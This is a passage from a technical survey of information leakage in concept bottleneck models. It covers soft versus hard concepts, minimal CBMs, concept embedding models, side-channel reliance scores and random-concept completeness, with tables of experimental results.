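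The amount of leakage also depends on technical choices unrelated to what the concepts mean. Mahinpei and colleagues built a dataset with two input features and three mutually exclusive concepts, whose true values predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. The encoder identified the right concept only 87.0% of the time, but a label predictor trained on its raw outputs reached 95.9% accuracy. Passing the outputs through a sigmoid lowered this to 89.5%.

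Mahinpei and colleagues also tested meaningless concepts. They drew random planes through the space of pixel values and labelled each image by the side on which it fell. With 100 such concepts, a model predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 92.4% accuracy when given the concept probabilities and 78.3% when given only 0s and 1s. A similar network working directly from the pixels reached 99%. The 78.3% isn't necessarily a sign of leakage, because the side of a random plane on which an image falls can be informative about the digit. The additional 14 points come from the extra information in the probabilities.

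### A missing concept, a spare neuron and decorrelation

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested what happens when a concept is missing. Their data had the same form as TabularToy with independent concepts. They trained a joint model on only two of the concepts and measured its AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A model given the true values of two concepts could reach an AUC of at most 0.875, but the joint model reached 0.999. Each of its two learned concepts predicted the missing one with an AUC of about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for a concept without leakage. The learned concepts also predicted their own true values with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98, so checking concept performance would have revealed little of the leakage.

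An extra, unlabelled neuron did not reliably absorb the missing concept or keep it out of the other neurons. Across random restarts, the extra neuron predicted the missing concept with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4, and the two named neurons still predicted it with AUCs of almost 0.7. Even the model trained on all three concepts had some interconcept leakage, with AUCs of about 0.65 where 0.5 was expected.

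Concept whitening, a technique that removes the correlations between learned concepts, didn't solve the problem either. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a whitened model to decide whether a digit from 1 to 6 is less than 4. They aligned one part of the representation with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", and left out "is a 3". A separate network could then predict any of the three concepts from any single part with over 95% accuracy. Uncorrelated variables can still share a lot of information. The method also checks purity on one summary number per concept, while the later layers receive a whole grid of activations. The final weights for the two aligned concepts were 0.874 and 0.056, although both concepts were equally important to the task, so the weights would be misleading as an explanation.

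### Keeping the uncertainty without the rest

The simplest remedy is to use hard concepts. Lockhart and colleagues used Monte-Carlo dropout to avoid the leakage but keep the encoder's uncertainty about a concept, which can be a legitimate clue. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and the Monte-Carlo version also does so at prediction time, so repeated passes over the same image give different outputs. They thresholded the output of each pass and averaged the results. If 7 out of 10 passes give "yes", the concept's value is 0.7.

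| Accuracy on the label | Thresholded once | Probabilities | Average of thresholded passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four clusters, concept useless | 0.495 | 0.856 | 0.497 |
| Odd or even, two digits removed | 0.505 | 0.673 | 0.502 |
| Odd or even, all digits | 0.596 | 0.642 | 0.598 |
| Clusters where uncertainty is a clue | 0.519 | 0.997 | 0.952 |

In the first two rows, accuracy falls to chance, as it should. In the third, the true concepts identify one odd and one even digit, and the other eight must be guessed, which gives an accuracy of 0.60. The method matches this. In the last row, the method keeps most of the benefit of uncertainty. Thresholding before averaging is essential. When Lockhart and colleagues averaged the probabilities instead, accuracy on the four clusters was 0.837.

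The last row also shows that "leakage" has a narrower meaning here than in most later work. In that dataset, the true concept barely helps predict the label, so a measure that compares learned concepts with true ones would count nearly all of the 0.952 as leakage. Lockhart and colleagues think a concept prediction should also express doubt about the concept.

### Leakage as a failure of alignment

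Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) objected in *GlanceNets* that the field had no clear definition of leakage. They start from the factors that generate an image, such as an object's shape, size and position, and assume that people understand some of them. A learned concept is aligned with one of these factors if fixing the factor fixes the concept, whatever values the other factors take, and if the concept rises or falls steadily with the factor. The bone-spur concept violates the first condition, because its value can be 0.8 or 0.9 when a bone spur is present, depending on the cartilage.

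A GlanceNet uses a variational autoencoder to pursue alignment. This is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Some of the numbers are concepts, trained on concept labels, and the label predictor receives only these. The others help to rebuild the image, so they can hold information that belongs to no concept, instead of the concepts holding it. Marconato and colleagues compared GlanceNets with CBMs on three image datasets at five levels of concept labelling, and the GlanceNets were better aligned in 13 of the 15 comparisons.

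Marconato and colleagues explain leakage as a problem of unfamiliar inputs. During training, some factors vary while others stay fixed. If the two groups are statistically dependent, the learned concepts will also reflect the fixed factors once these begin to vary. More labels for the known concepts don't help. A GlanceNet therefore rejects an input if it reconstructs the image poorly or if the concepts lie far from those of every known class. They set the threshold for each test so that 95% of the training examples pass.

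In their version of the MNIST test, which differs from the original, they trained the encoder only on 4s and 5s, then trained a linear classifier to separate odd from even among the other eight digits. They replaced the answer for each rejected image with a random label and measured leakage as $2\,|\text{accuracy} - 1/2|$, which is 0 at chance accuracy. In a second test, on dSprites, the training shapes were all near the centre of the image, and the later task depended on position.

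| Leakage | CBM | GlanceNet without rejection | GlanceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28% | 30% | 2% |
| dSprites | 80% | 98% | close to 0 |

Better alignment did not reduce leakage in these tests, as the middle column shows. The whole reduction came from rejection, and a model that rejected every input would score 0% by this measure. On MNIST, the GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the test images. That is sensible for a model trained only on 4s and 5s, but rejection wouldn't help with the knee x-rays, where every patient resembles those in the training data.

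A later paper on alignment, *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023), describes GlanceNets as, to its authors' knowledge, the only CBM that explicitly optimises for alignment. It adds that GlanceNets need a moderate but non-trivial number of concept labels, and that interpretability requires alignment with the user's concepts.

### Penalising everything except the concept

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* traces leakage to the training objective. A CBM's concept loss trains each part of the representation, $z_j$, to predict its concept $c_j$, which maximises $I(Z_j;C_j)$. The loss does not penalise $z_j$ for containing other information. Even a $z_j$ that contained the entire image would satisfy it perfectly, because the concept could still be recovered. Almudévar and colleagues therefore add a penalty on $I(Z_j;X \mid C_j)$, the information about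 the input that $z_j$ contains beyond the concept's true value, and call the result a minimal CBM.

Their derivation uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The encoder adds random noise, so each input gives a distribution $p(z_j \mid x)$ instead of a single value. The penalty is then

$$I(Z_j;X \mid C_j) = \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{KL}\big(p(z_j \mid x)\,\|\,p(z_j \mid c_j)\big)\Big]$$

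It is 0 if every x-ray with a bone spur gives the same distribution. The difficulty is $p(z_j \mid c_j)$, an average over all inputs with the same concept value, which nobody can compute exactly. Almudévar and colleagues replace it with a simple distribution $q(z_j \mid c_j)$ of their own choice. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the logarithm gives

$$I(Z_j;X \mid C_j) = \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{KL}\big(p(z_j \mid x)\,\|\,q(z_j \mid c_j)\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{KL}\big(p(z_j \mid c_j)\,\|\,q(z_j \mid c_j)\big)\Big]$$

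The second term is never negative, so the first is an upper bound on the leaked information, and minimising it pushes the leakage down. If both distributions are normal with the same variance $\sigma^2$, one centred on the encoder's output $f_j(x)$ and the other on a target $g(c_j)$, the divergence simplifies to a squared error:

$$D_{KL}\big(p(z_j \mid x)\,\|\,q(z_j \mid c_j)\big) = \frac{\big(f_j(x) - g(c_j)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

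For yes-or-no concepts, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and $\sigma$ is 1. The total loss is the task loss, plus $\beta$ times the concept losses, plus $\gamma$ times the squared errors.

Suppose that, among patients with a bone spur, the encoder outputs 4 for those who need surgery and 2 for those who don't. Each output is 1 away from the target of 3, so the divergence is 0.5 for each patient, and it falls to 0 if both groups get 3. With the decimals, the encoder could shrink the gap and still leak the information, but here the noise hides a small gap. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the label predictor can tell the groups apart 84% of the time with a gap of 2, but only 50.4% of the time with a gap of 0.02.

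To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some of the known properties of each dataset from the concept set. They measured leakage as the share of uncertainty about the withheld properties that the representation removes, beyond what the true concepts already explain. MPI3D contains images of objects on a robot arm, Shapes3D is another name for 3dshapes, CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and AwA2 is a later version of Animals with Attributes. These are the results for an ordinary CBM and for the minimal CBM with the largest $\gamma$ tested:

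| Dataset | Leakage, CBM | Leakage, minimal CBM | Task accuracy, CBM | Task accuracy, minimal CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

Concept accuracy fell by no more than half a percentage point on any dataset. The ordinary CBMs also retained properties irrelevant to the task, such as the vertical position of the robot arm, while the minimal CBMs removed these completely even with the smallest $\gamma$. When Almudévar and colleagues corrected several concepts at once, the ordinary CBM's error sometimes rose, and the minimal CBMs generally responded better.

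The penalty worked best on synthetic images, where every model predicted the concepts perfectly. On CIFAR-10, where concept accuracy was about 85%, it removed almost no leakage. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that the encoder's capacity limits the method on varied images. The squared error may also contribute. If the encoder can predict a concept's presence with only 90% probability from an image, the output with the smallest expected error is $0.9 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 2.4$. At 80% it is 1.8. The output therefore still carries information about the encoder's uncertainty and anything correlated with it.

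### A leakage loss for images and text

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, penalise concept-task leakage directly. Their model, f-CBM, takes an image and a text together. For each concept, their loss subtracts the true concept's mutual information with the label from the learned concept's, divides the difference by $H(Y)$, and squares the result. Because of the square, the loss also penalises a learned concept with too little information about the label. They estimate the mutual information from smooth density curves because counting values in bins would give no gradient for training.

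They tested the loss on news articles with photographs in four categories (sports, music, food and technology), using 195 concepts proposed by a language model. Adding the loss lowered task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075 and accuracy from 98.18% to 97.97%. In a separate comparison, they replaced the linear label predictor with one that learns a curve for each concept's contribution to each class. This lowered task leakage from 0.208 to 0.145 and halved the concept error, probably because the encoder no longer had to compensate for a label predictor that was too simple.

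For example, the concept "athletic performance" had clearly different values for articles on food, music and technology early in training, although nothing about athletics justifies this. Later, its value distributions for these three topics were almost the same, while sports articles remained distinct.

The lower score is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because it is closely related to the score that the loss minimises. Moreau and colleagues' intervention test is a more independent check. As they replaced more predicted concepts with true ones, f-CBM was the only one of four models whose accuracy rose consistently. But the loss treats concepts one at a time, so it would not penalise two concepts whose decimals reveal the label only in combination, like the tosses in XOR.

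### The price when concepts are missing

A simple identity gives the cost of removing all leakage. If the input determines the concepts, then

$$I(X;Y) = I(C;Y) + I(X;Y \mid C)$$

A bottleneck without leakage can pass on at most the first term on the right. The second term is 0 when the concept set is complete. In TabularToy with one concept missing, it is 0.5 bits, and accuracy without leakage can't exceed 75%. The leaky two-concept models of Mahinpei and colleagues exceeded 90% when $\lambda$ was at most 0.1, but their accuracy dropped markedly at larger values.

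The much larger losses on MPI3D and Shapes3D reflect how Almudévar and colleagues built the tasks. On MPI3D, for example, the object's shape followed from the concepts together with the arm's horizontal position, which they withheld. Two other designs that predict the label from binary concepts reached only 24.2% on MPI3D and 29.7% on Shapes3D, so the minimal CBMs were probably close to the highest accuracy the concepts allowed. On CUB, the minimal CBM lost only about 4 points without 15 of the 27 groups of attributes, because the remaining attributes still identify most species.

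A model can lose less accuracy under a weaker penalty. With the smallest $\gamma$, the minimal CBM kept 92.7% accuracy on MPI3D while leakage fell from 28.1% to 10.7%. On Shapes3D, leakage fell to 2.5% and accuracy stayed at 100%. But the strictest penalty reduced accuracy on this dataset to 30.1%, so the remaining 2.5% leakage must have supplied most of what the model needed for the task. A low leakage score therefore doesn't guarantee that the predictions depend mainly on the named concepts.

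Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lost accuracy shouldn't count against their method, since it came from information outside the model's named concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues would use the same information to improve the concept set. They take it as a sign that the set needs revision if soft concepts predict the label much better than hard ones. In their example, a shop's acidic grapefruit and small apples sell, while its other grapefruit and apples don't. The concepts "is a grapefruit" and "is an apple" are useless for predicting sales, because about half of each fruit sells. Replacing them with "is an acidic grapefruit" and "is a small apple" makes the prediction perfect without any leakage, but someone has to recognise the distinction and relabel the data.

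## The view that some leakage is needed when concepts are missing

Relabelling the fruit works because someone can tell what the old concepts missed. Often nobody can tell, or the new labels would cost too much. In a 2026 ICML paper, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a CBM needs some leakage in such cases. The argument has three premises.

The first premise is that annotated concept sets are usually incomplete. Labelling every training image with every relevant concept is expensive, and the people who choose the concepts can't foresee what later tasks will require. Some newer methods use language and vision models to propose and label the concepts. But the resulting CBMs still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks, which suggests their concepts are still incomplete. The methods also depend on concepts that can be put into words and on models that are reliable in the field, and specialised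 tasks may have neither.

The second premise is that a bottleneck without leakage can't pass on the missing information, $I(Y;X \mid C)$. This follows from the identity that gives the information lost by removing leakage. When Espinosa Zarlenga trained soft CBMs on CUB with varying numbers of concepts, missing concepts hurt the models with little task leakage the most.

The third premise is that people won't accept the lost accuracy in return for a more interpretable model. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this a weak assumption and cites two user studies in support. If all three premises hold, the missing information has to reach the label predictor some other way, and any way it does so is leakage.

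The third premise is the easiest to dispute, because it depends on how the model is used. A hospital that must justify each decision might accept more errors in return for answers it can trace. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, accept that the accuracy gap matters but reject side channels, which let part of the prediction bypass the concepts. They train the label predictor both to predict the labels and to imitate an opaque classifier. This can teach it to use the concept values better, but it can't add information to them. If the accuracy exceeds what the true concepts support, the extra information must already have been in the learned values.

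### Designs that admit the missing information

The best-known design is the concept embedding model (CEM). Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, gave each concept two vectors instead of one number. The encoder computes both from the image, $\hat{c}_i^+$ for the case that the concept is present and $\hat{c}_i^-$ for the case that it is absent. A scoring function trained on the concept labels turns the pair into a probability $\hat{p}_i$, and the label predictor receives the mixture

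$$\hat{c}_i^- + \hat{p}_i\,\big(\hat{c}_i^+ - \hat{c}_i^-\big)$$

Suppose a CEM in the park has only the red-wing concept. For the shaded photograph of species A, it might compute the vectors (3, 1) and (−3, 1) and a red-wing probability of 0.2, which gives the mixture (−1.8, 1). When the birdwatcher sets the probability to 1, the mixture becomes (3, 1). If the second entry is 1 for birds with a pointed beak and −1 for the others, the mixture still indicates the beak shape after the correction. In a soft CBM, her correction would overwrite the bottleneck's only number, along with any information it carried about the beak.

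During training, RandInt sets each $\hat{p}_i$ to the concept's true value with a probability of 0.25, so the label predictor also learns from corrected vectors. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the CEM sorted faces into 256 classes with only six concepts and was about 5% more accurate than a similar network trained without concepts. The vectors contain more information than the concepts they are named after. On CUB, the vectors for "has white wings" formed one cluster for birds with white wings and one for the rest, and within each cluster birds of the same species lay close together.

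A hybrid CBM predicts one number per concept and adds a set of unnamed activations $z$, which no concept loss constrains. The label predictor $f(\hat{c}, z)$ uses both the predicted concepts $\hat{c}$ and $z$. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the hybrid models they tested were accurate, but that correcting the predicted concepts had little effect on the predicted labels.

Other residual models combine two predictions. A hybrid post-hoc CBM, for example, computes a score for each class from the concepts and adds a second score computed directly from the network's activations. In most such designs, correcting a concept leaves the unnamed part as it was, even if that part contains related information. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore model the concept logits $z_c$ and the residual logits $z_r$ with one joint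 normal distribution. If a person corrects all the concepts to $z_c^{\text{int}}$, the expected residual logits become

$$\mu_r + \Sigma_{rc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\big(z_c^{\text{int}} - \mu_c\big)$$

where $\mu$ stands for the predicted means and $\Sigma$ for the covariances. With one concept of variance 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with one residual logit, a correction that raises the concept from −1 to 3 raises the residual logit by 2.

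### What makes leakage benign

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it supplies the missing information and leaves each concept separately correctable. The definition splits a learned concept $\hat{C}_i$ into $\bar{C}_i$, the part that a correction changes, and $R_i$, the rest. All the remainders together are $R$, and the subscript $-i$ means "all concepts except $i$". The definition has two conditions:

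$$\text{Sufficiency:}\quad I(Y;R \mid C) \approx I(Y;X \mid C)$$

$$\text{Localisation:}\quad I(Y;\bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y;C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

Sufficiency means that the remainders contain all the information in the input about the label beyond what the true concepts provide. Localisation means that the editable part of a concept adds as much information about the label as the true concept does, so the model hasn't stored a second copy elsewhere. In a hybrid CBM, the unnamed activations serve as a shared remainder for all concepts.

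Suppose a hybrid model in the park has a perfectly accurate red-wing concept and one unnamed activation. Since wing and beak each supply 1 bit about the species, both quantities should equal 1:

| Content of the unnamed activation | Sufficiency: $I(Y;R \mid C)$ | Localisation: $I(Y;\bar{C} \mid R)$ |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 1 |
| shape of the beak | 1 | 1 |
| species | 1 | 0 |

Only the second model has benign leakage. In the third, the label predictor can ignore the wing concept, so a birdwatcher who corrects that concept may not change the predicted label.

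The formula for localisation doesn't always match this intention. Suppose the label is the XOR of two coin tosses and only the first toss is a named concept. The first toss gives 0 bits about the label on its own, but 1 bit if the unnamed activation contains the second toss, so the cleanest possible model fails the condition. If the unnamed activation contains the label itself, the first toss adds 0 bits, and the model passes both conditions although it doesn't need the concept. The formula works as intended only if a concept gives the same amount of information about the label with and without the missing information.

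Even where the definition works, it covers only the representation, so a label predictor may still ignore a well-separated concept. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore claims only that benign leakage makes accurate and correctable models possible. Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, later proved that meeting the two conditions doesn't guarantee that corrections help.

### The loss under full correction

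To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective. It is the task loss when every concept has its true value:

$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c));\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $g(x \mid C := c)$ is the encoder's output after someone has corrected all the concepts. The term requires one extra pass through the label predictor, and adding it to a CEM lengthened training by about 10%. In a CBM without a side channel, increasing the term's weight brings training closer to independent training.

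The link to sufficiency takes a few steps. Assume that a correction inserts exactly the true concepts and leaves $R$ as it was. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the average loss is $H(Y \mid C,R)$ plus a penalty for any gap between the predicted and the true label probabilities. If the label predictor is flexible enough to match the true probabilities, the penalty can fall to 0, which leaves

$$\min_f L_{\text{int}} = H(Y \mid C,R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y;R \mid C)$$

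Training can't change $H(Y \mid C)$, so the loss can fall further only if $I(Y;R \mid C)$ rises. This term can't exceed $I(Y;X \mid C)$, because the encoder computes $R$ from the input $X$.

The loss doesn't enforce localisation in the same way. In the park, $L_{\text{int}}$ can reach 0 whether an unnamed activation contains the beak or the species. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that training will favour the beak because neural networks tend to learn simpler solutions. If a correction already supplies the wing colour, encoding it again elsewhere makes the solution more complex.

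One experiment supports this hypothesis. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network on a version of CUB with 22 concepts, without a concept loss, but treated 22 of its neurons as concepts when computing $L_{\text{int}}$. The network learned to respond to corrections, and those neurons predicted their assigned concepts with a mean AUC of 80.79%, where 50% is chance. So concept information moves into the neurons that people edit. But the test doesn't show that the information left the other neurons, which localisation also requires.

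### Twenty-two concepts and 500 unnamed activations

The main comparison used the same version of CUB, which keeps a random 7 of the 28 attribute groups. The hybrid CBM had 500 unnamed activations besides its 22 concepts and was trained with $L_{\text{int}}$ at a weight of 5. The independent CBM served as the model with minimal leakage.

| | Independent CBM | Hybrid CBM with $L_{\text{int}}$ |
|---|---|---|
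| Task accuracy | 47.61% | 73.31% |
| Mean concept AUC | 93.90% | 93.65% |

The hybrid model identified far more birds and predicted the concepts almost equally well. But missing concepts explain only part of the difference. Marcou and colleagues also used a 22-concept version of CUB and trained a linear classifier on the true concept values:

| Task accuracy | CUB, 22 of 112 concepts | Animals with Attributes 2, 9 of 85 concepts |
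|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on true concepts | 84.91% | 76.20% |
| Hard CBM | 47.87% | 68.20% |
| CEM | 64.77% | 91.87% |
| Residual model with $L_{\text{int}}$ | 68.20% | 91.77% |
| Opaque network | 64.77% | 92.50% |

On CUB, a classifier given the 22 true concepts reaches about 85% accuracy, so the hard CBM reaches only 48% mostly because it misreads concepts. CUB's class-level labels make this worse, since some "true" attributes aren't visible in the photograph. The unnamed activations may therefore help mainly by compensating for errors in the named concepts. They would then have to carry information about the named concepts, which goes against the aim of localisation. The animal dataset supports the argument better. There, the leaky models beat the classifier given true concepts by more than 15 points, so they must be using information that this classifier lacks or can't exploit.

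Espinosa Zarlenga then checked whether the hybrid model uses concepts in the same way as the independent one. Both have linear label predictors, so every species has one weight for each activation. For each species, the test counts how many of the five activations with the largest weights are the same in two models.

| Models compared | Average overlap, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Two independent CBMs with different random seeds | 4.45 |
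| Hybrid CBM with $L_{\text{int}}$ and independent CBM | 4.31 |
| Hybrid CBM without $L_{\text{int}}$ and independent CBM | 2.01 |

Two random sets of five activations, each drawn from the same 522, would share about 0.05 activations on average. The result also holds for lists longer than the top five. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the hybrid model uses concepts much as the independent one does, and asks why only the independent one should count as interpretable.

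The experiment shows that $L_{\text{int}}$ changes which activations have the largest weights, but not how much of a decision comes from the other activations. Suppose five named concepts have weights of 1, the other 17 have weights of 0.2, and the 500 unnamed activations have weights of 0.05. The named concepts then have a total weight of 8.4 and the unnamed activations 25, about three quarters of the total, although no unnamed activation is in the top five. An activation's contribution also depends on its value, which can't exceed 1 for a concept but has no such limit for an unnamed activation.

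The accuracies suggest that the hybrid model relies heavily on its unnamed activations. If removing them lowered its accuracy from 73.31% to the independent CBM's 47.61% or below, at least 25.7% of the birds would go from a right answer to a wrong one. A user who reads only the 22 concepts couldn't tell which birds these are.

### Measuring how much a model relies on its side channel

According to Espinosa Zarlenga, the claim that leakage makes a model less interpretable can't be tested until someone says how to measure interpretability. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, had already proposed a suitable measure. They run a model once as usual and once with the side channel fixed at a value that doesn't depend on the input, such as its average over the training data. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS)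 is the share of inputs for which the two predictions agree:

$$\text{SIS} = P\big(\hat{y}_{\text{with}} = \hat{y}_{\text{without}}\big)$$

Debot and Marra tested CEMs and several other designs on CelebA and on MNIST-Addition, where the task is to add two handwritten digits. They used hard concepts, so information couldn't leak through fractional concept values. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on MNIST-Addition, where the concepts are the digits and determine the sum. No information was missing there, but the models still used the side channel because it was available.

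Adding a penalty for disagreement between the two predictions changed this. On MNIST-Addition, models with a flexible label predictor reached high accuracy without relying on the side channel, while models with a linear label predictor became either accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. For instance, a linear predictor can't compute XOR from two concepts alone, but it can if the side channel supplies the combinations "first but not second" and "second but not first". A side channel can therefore make up for missing concepts and also for a label predictor that is too simple.

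The penalty also changed the weights of a linear model that predicts whether a face in CelebA looks young. Without the penalty, many of the ten largest weights belonged to unnamed activations. Adding it moved the large weights to concepts such as grey hair and shifted the total weight towards the concepts, which the top-five test does not measure. The two models had almost the same accuracy, 84.94% and 84.75%.

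Completeness scores don't measure this reliance. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed one in 2022 for models with side channels, $I(Y;C)/I(Y;C,X)$. It is 1 if the concepts contain all the information the input has about the label. Debot and Marra describe a linear model that puts all its weight on one unnamed activation computed from the same information as the concepts. Its completeness score is 1, but a user can't learn from its weights how any concept affects the answer.

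*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures how much a model relies on its concepts and its side channel by randomly permuting each across test inputs and comparing how far accuracy falls. Dropout on the side channel during training shifted reliance towards the concepts. On the image dataset FMNIST, the model came to rely more on the concepts than on the side channel at a dropout rate of about 0.3 when the concept set was complete, but only at about 0.75 when it was incomplete.

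When concepts are missing, penalising the side channel eventually lowers accuracy. In the park example, the model with benign leakage has an SIS of at most 0.5. Without information about the beak, it must give the same answer for every red-winged bird, so it can match its usual answer for A or B, but not both. Raising the score to 1 would lower its accuracy to 50%. The penalty can remove unnecessary reliance on a side channel, but someone still has to decide how much of the remaining reliance to accept.

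### Whether a partial explanation is enough

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful. Experts also explain their decisions incompletely, and users can see which concepts a leaky model detected and correct them. With an incomplete concept set, a model without leakage would also explain its outputs only partially, and it would be much less accurate.

This comparison leaves out the difference between explaining a label and explaining a prediction. If bone spurs alone can't determine who needs surgery, no model can use them to fully explain the need for surgery. But the concepts in a hard CBM without a side channel can fully explain its prediction, even a wrong one, whereas a hybrid model's prediction also depends on unnamed activations. That dependence matters more to someone who has to check the model's reasoning than to someone who mainly wants accurate answers.

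It also matters for shortcuts, such as the mark that the surgical hospital prints on its x-rays. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this concern as legitimate but treats it as a general problem of neural networks, outside the scope of the argument. Still, the mark can affect the prediction directly through a side channel, even if every concept is corrected. Running the model with and without its side channel, as Debot and Marra do to compute their score, would at least show a radiologist which patients' predictions were changed by the unnamed activations.

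## The view that neither completeness nor low leakage secures human meaning

On this view, a concept set can be complete and free of leakage and still mean nothing to the people who use it. Completeness and leakage both measure how much information the concepts contain, and the same information can be encoded in many ways that nobody could interpret. Someone who reads "red wing: 0.9" assumes that the number describes the wing, but neither measure tests that assumption.

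Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) recognized part of the problem in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, a revision of the paper that introduced the completeness score. They noted that if the score is very high but the discovered concepts make no sense to people, the network may rely on concepts that are hard to explain. The score can't distinguish this case from one in which the concepts are clear.

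### Scrambled and random concepts can be complete

The completeness score depends on the best accuracy that any map $g$ can reach from the concept scores $v$. Suppose someone replaces $v$ with $T(v)$, where $T$ is invertible, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. For every map $g$ that worked on the old scores, the map $g' = g \circ T^{-1}$ works equally well on the new ones:

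$$g'(T(v)) = g(T^{-1}(T(v))) = g(v)$$

The same argument works in reverse, so both sets of scores have the same completeness. In the park example, we can replace "pointed beak" with "wing and beak agree", which holds if a bird has both properties or neither. Species A, B, C and D then have the values (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1). These values identify every species, so completeness is still 1, but a birdwatcher who reads the second number as "pointed beak" will be wrong about the beaks of C and D.

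A complicated code may be too hard for the network that serves as $g$ to undo, which excludes that code. But the codes that are hard for the network aren't necessarily the ones that are hard for people. A small network can easily undo a rotation that mixes a hundred concept scores together, while a person couldn't read any of the mixed scores.

Random concepts can also be complete. Let $\phi(x)$ be a vector of $d$ activations, and let the $m$ concept directions be the rows of a matrix $C$. Without a threshold, the scores are $v = C\phi(x)$. If the directions are random and $m \geq d$, then $d$ of them are almost certainly independent, and

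$$\phi(x) = (C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top v$$

The map $g$ can therefore rebuild the activations exactly. The upper part of the network then returns its usual predictions, so completeness is at least 1. Yeh and colleagues also rescale the scores to length 1, but they do the same to the activations, so $g$ can restore the scale.

How well the threshold $\beta$ prevents this depends on its value. In a layer with 500 activations, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given activation vector, with a typical dot product of $1/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.045$. The threshold of 0.2 that Yeh and colleagues used for their synthetic images would set nearly all such scores to 0. But for the animal photographs they used $\beta = 0$, which removes only negative scores. Adding the opposite of each direction restores these, so $2d$ directions are enough to guarantee completeness. They used only 53 concepts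 for those photographs, far fewer than the activations in a typical layer, so this guarantee didn't apply.

### Random words in place of concepts

The argument matters more for recent CBMs that take their concepts from language. Many use CLIP, a network trained on captioned images that converts images and texts into comparable lists of numbers, called embeddings. The value of "red wing" is the similarity between the photograph's embedding and that phrase's embedding. This avoids labelling concepts by hand, but each phrase is now just a direction in the embedding space, and a model may use hundreds of them.

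Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved how much a layer of random concepts can preserve. Their theorem assumes that the concept values and the class scores are both linear functions. Take any linear classifier $w^\top z + b$ on an embedding $z$ of $d$ numbers, and reconstruct its output as well as possible from $k$ random concepts. The expected squared error satisfies

$$E(k) \leq \begin{cases} \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert^2 & \text{if } k < d \\ 0 & \text{if } k \geq d \end{cases}$$

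where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the embeddings along the direction in which they vary most. The fraction $k/d$ appears because $k$ random directions capture, on average, that share of the squared length of $w$.

Wang and Paschke (2026) gave a related result for classification in *Concept Flow Models*. If weighted sums of the embedding can separate the classes, weighted sums of random concept values very probably can too, once the number of concepts is on the order of $d$. Far fewer were enough in their tests, which used embeddings of 512 numbers and random phrases drawn from a dictionary. On CIFAR-10, 64 phrases gave 90% accuracy, although the bound of Srivastava and colleagues would still allow 87.5% of its maximum error. A classifier can be accurate despite large errors in its scores, as long as the right class still scores highest.

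They then compared random phrases with concepts from LaBo, a method that asks a language model for concepts and selects the most useful. UCF-101 contains images of human actions, and TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes. These are the accuracies:

| Dataset | Number of concepts | Random phrases | LaBo concepts | Linear classifier on the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.20% | 90.93% | 94.59% |
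| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.50% | 70.98% | 77.53% |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.78% | 69.86% | 75.25% |
| UCF-101 | 202 | 79.15% | 84.62% | 95.00% |
| CUB | 400 | 52.23% | 65.13% | 71.68% |

Choosing the concepts carefully adds at most 2.5 points of accuracy on the three datasets of general objects. It adds almost 13 on CUB, so the content of the phrases matters for telling similar birds apart. But accuracy on general objects gives almost no information about whether the concepts fit the images. For one photograph of a cat, the most active concepts in an ordinary CBM included "vehicle body paint" and "side doors".

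Tapli and colleagues found the same problem with even less suitable concepts. On ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, linear CBMs exceeded 85% accuracy with random strings of letters and with terms from Roman law. The reason is simple algebra. If the concept values are $W_c f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the embedding, then the class scores are

$$W_f W_c f(x) = W f(x)$$

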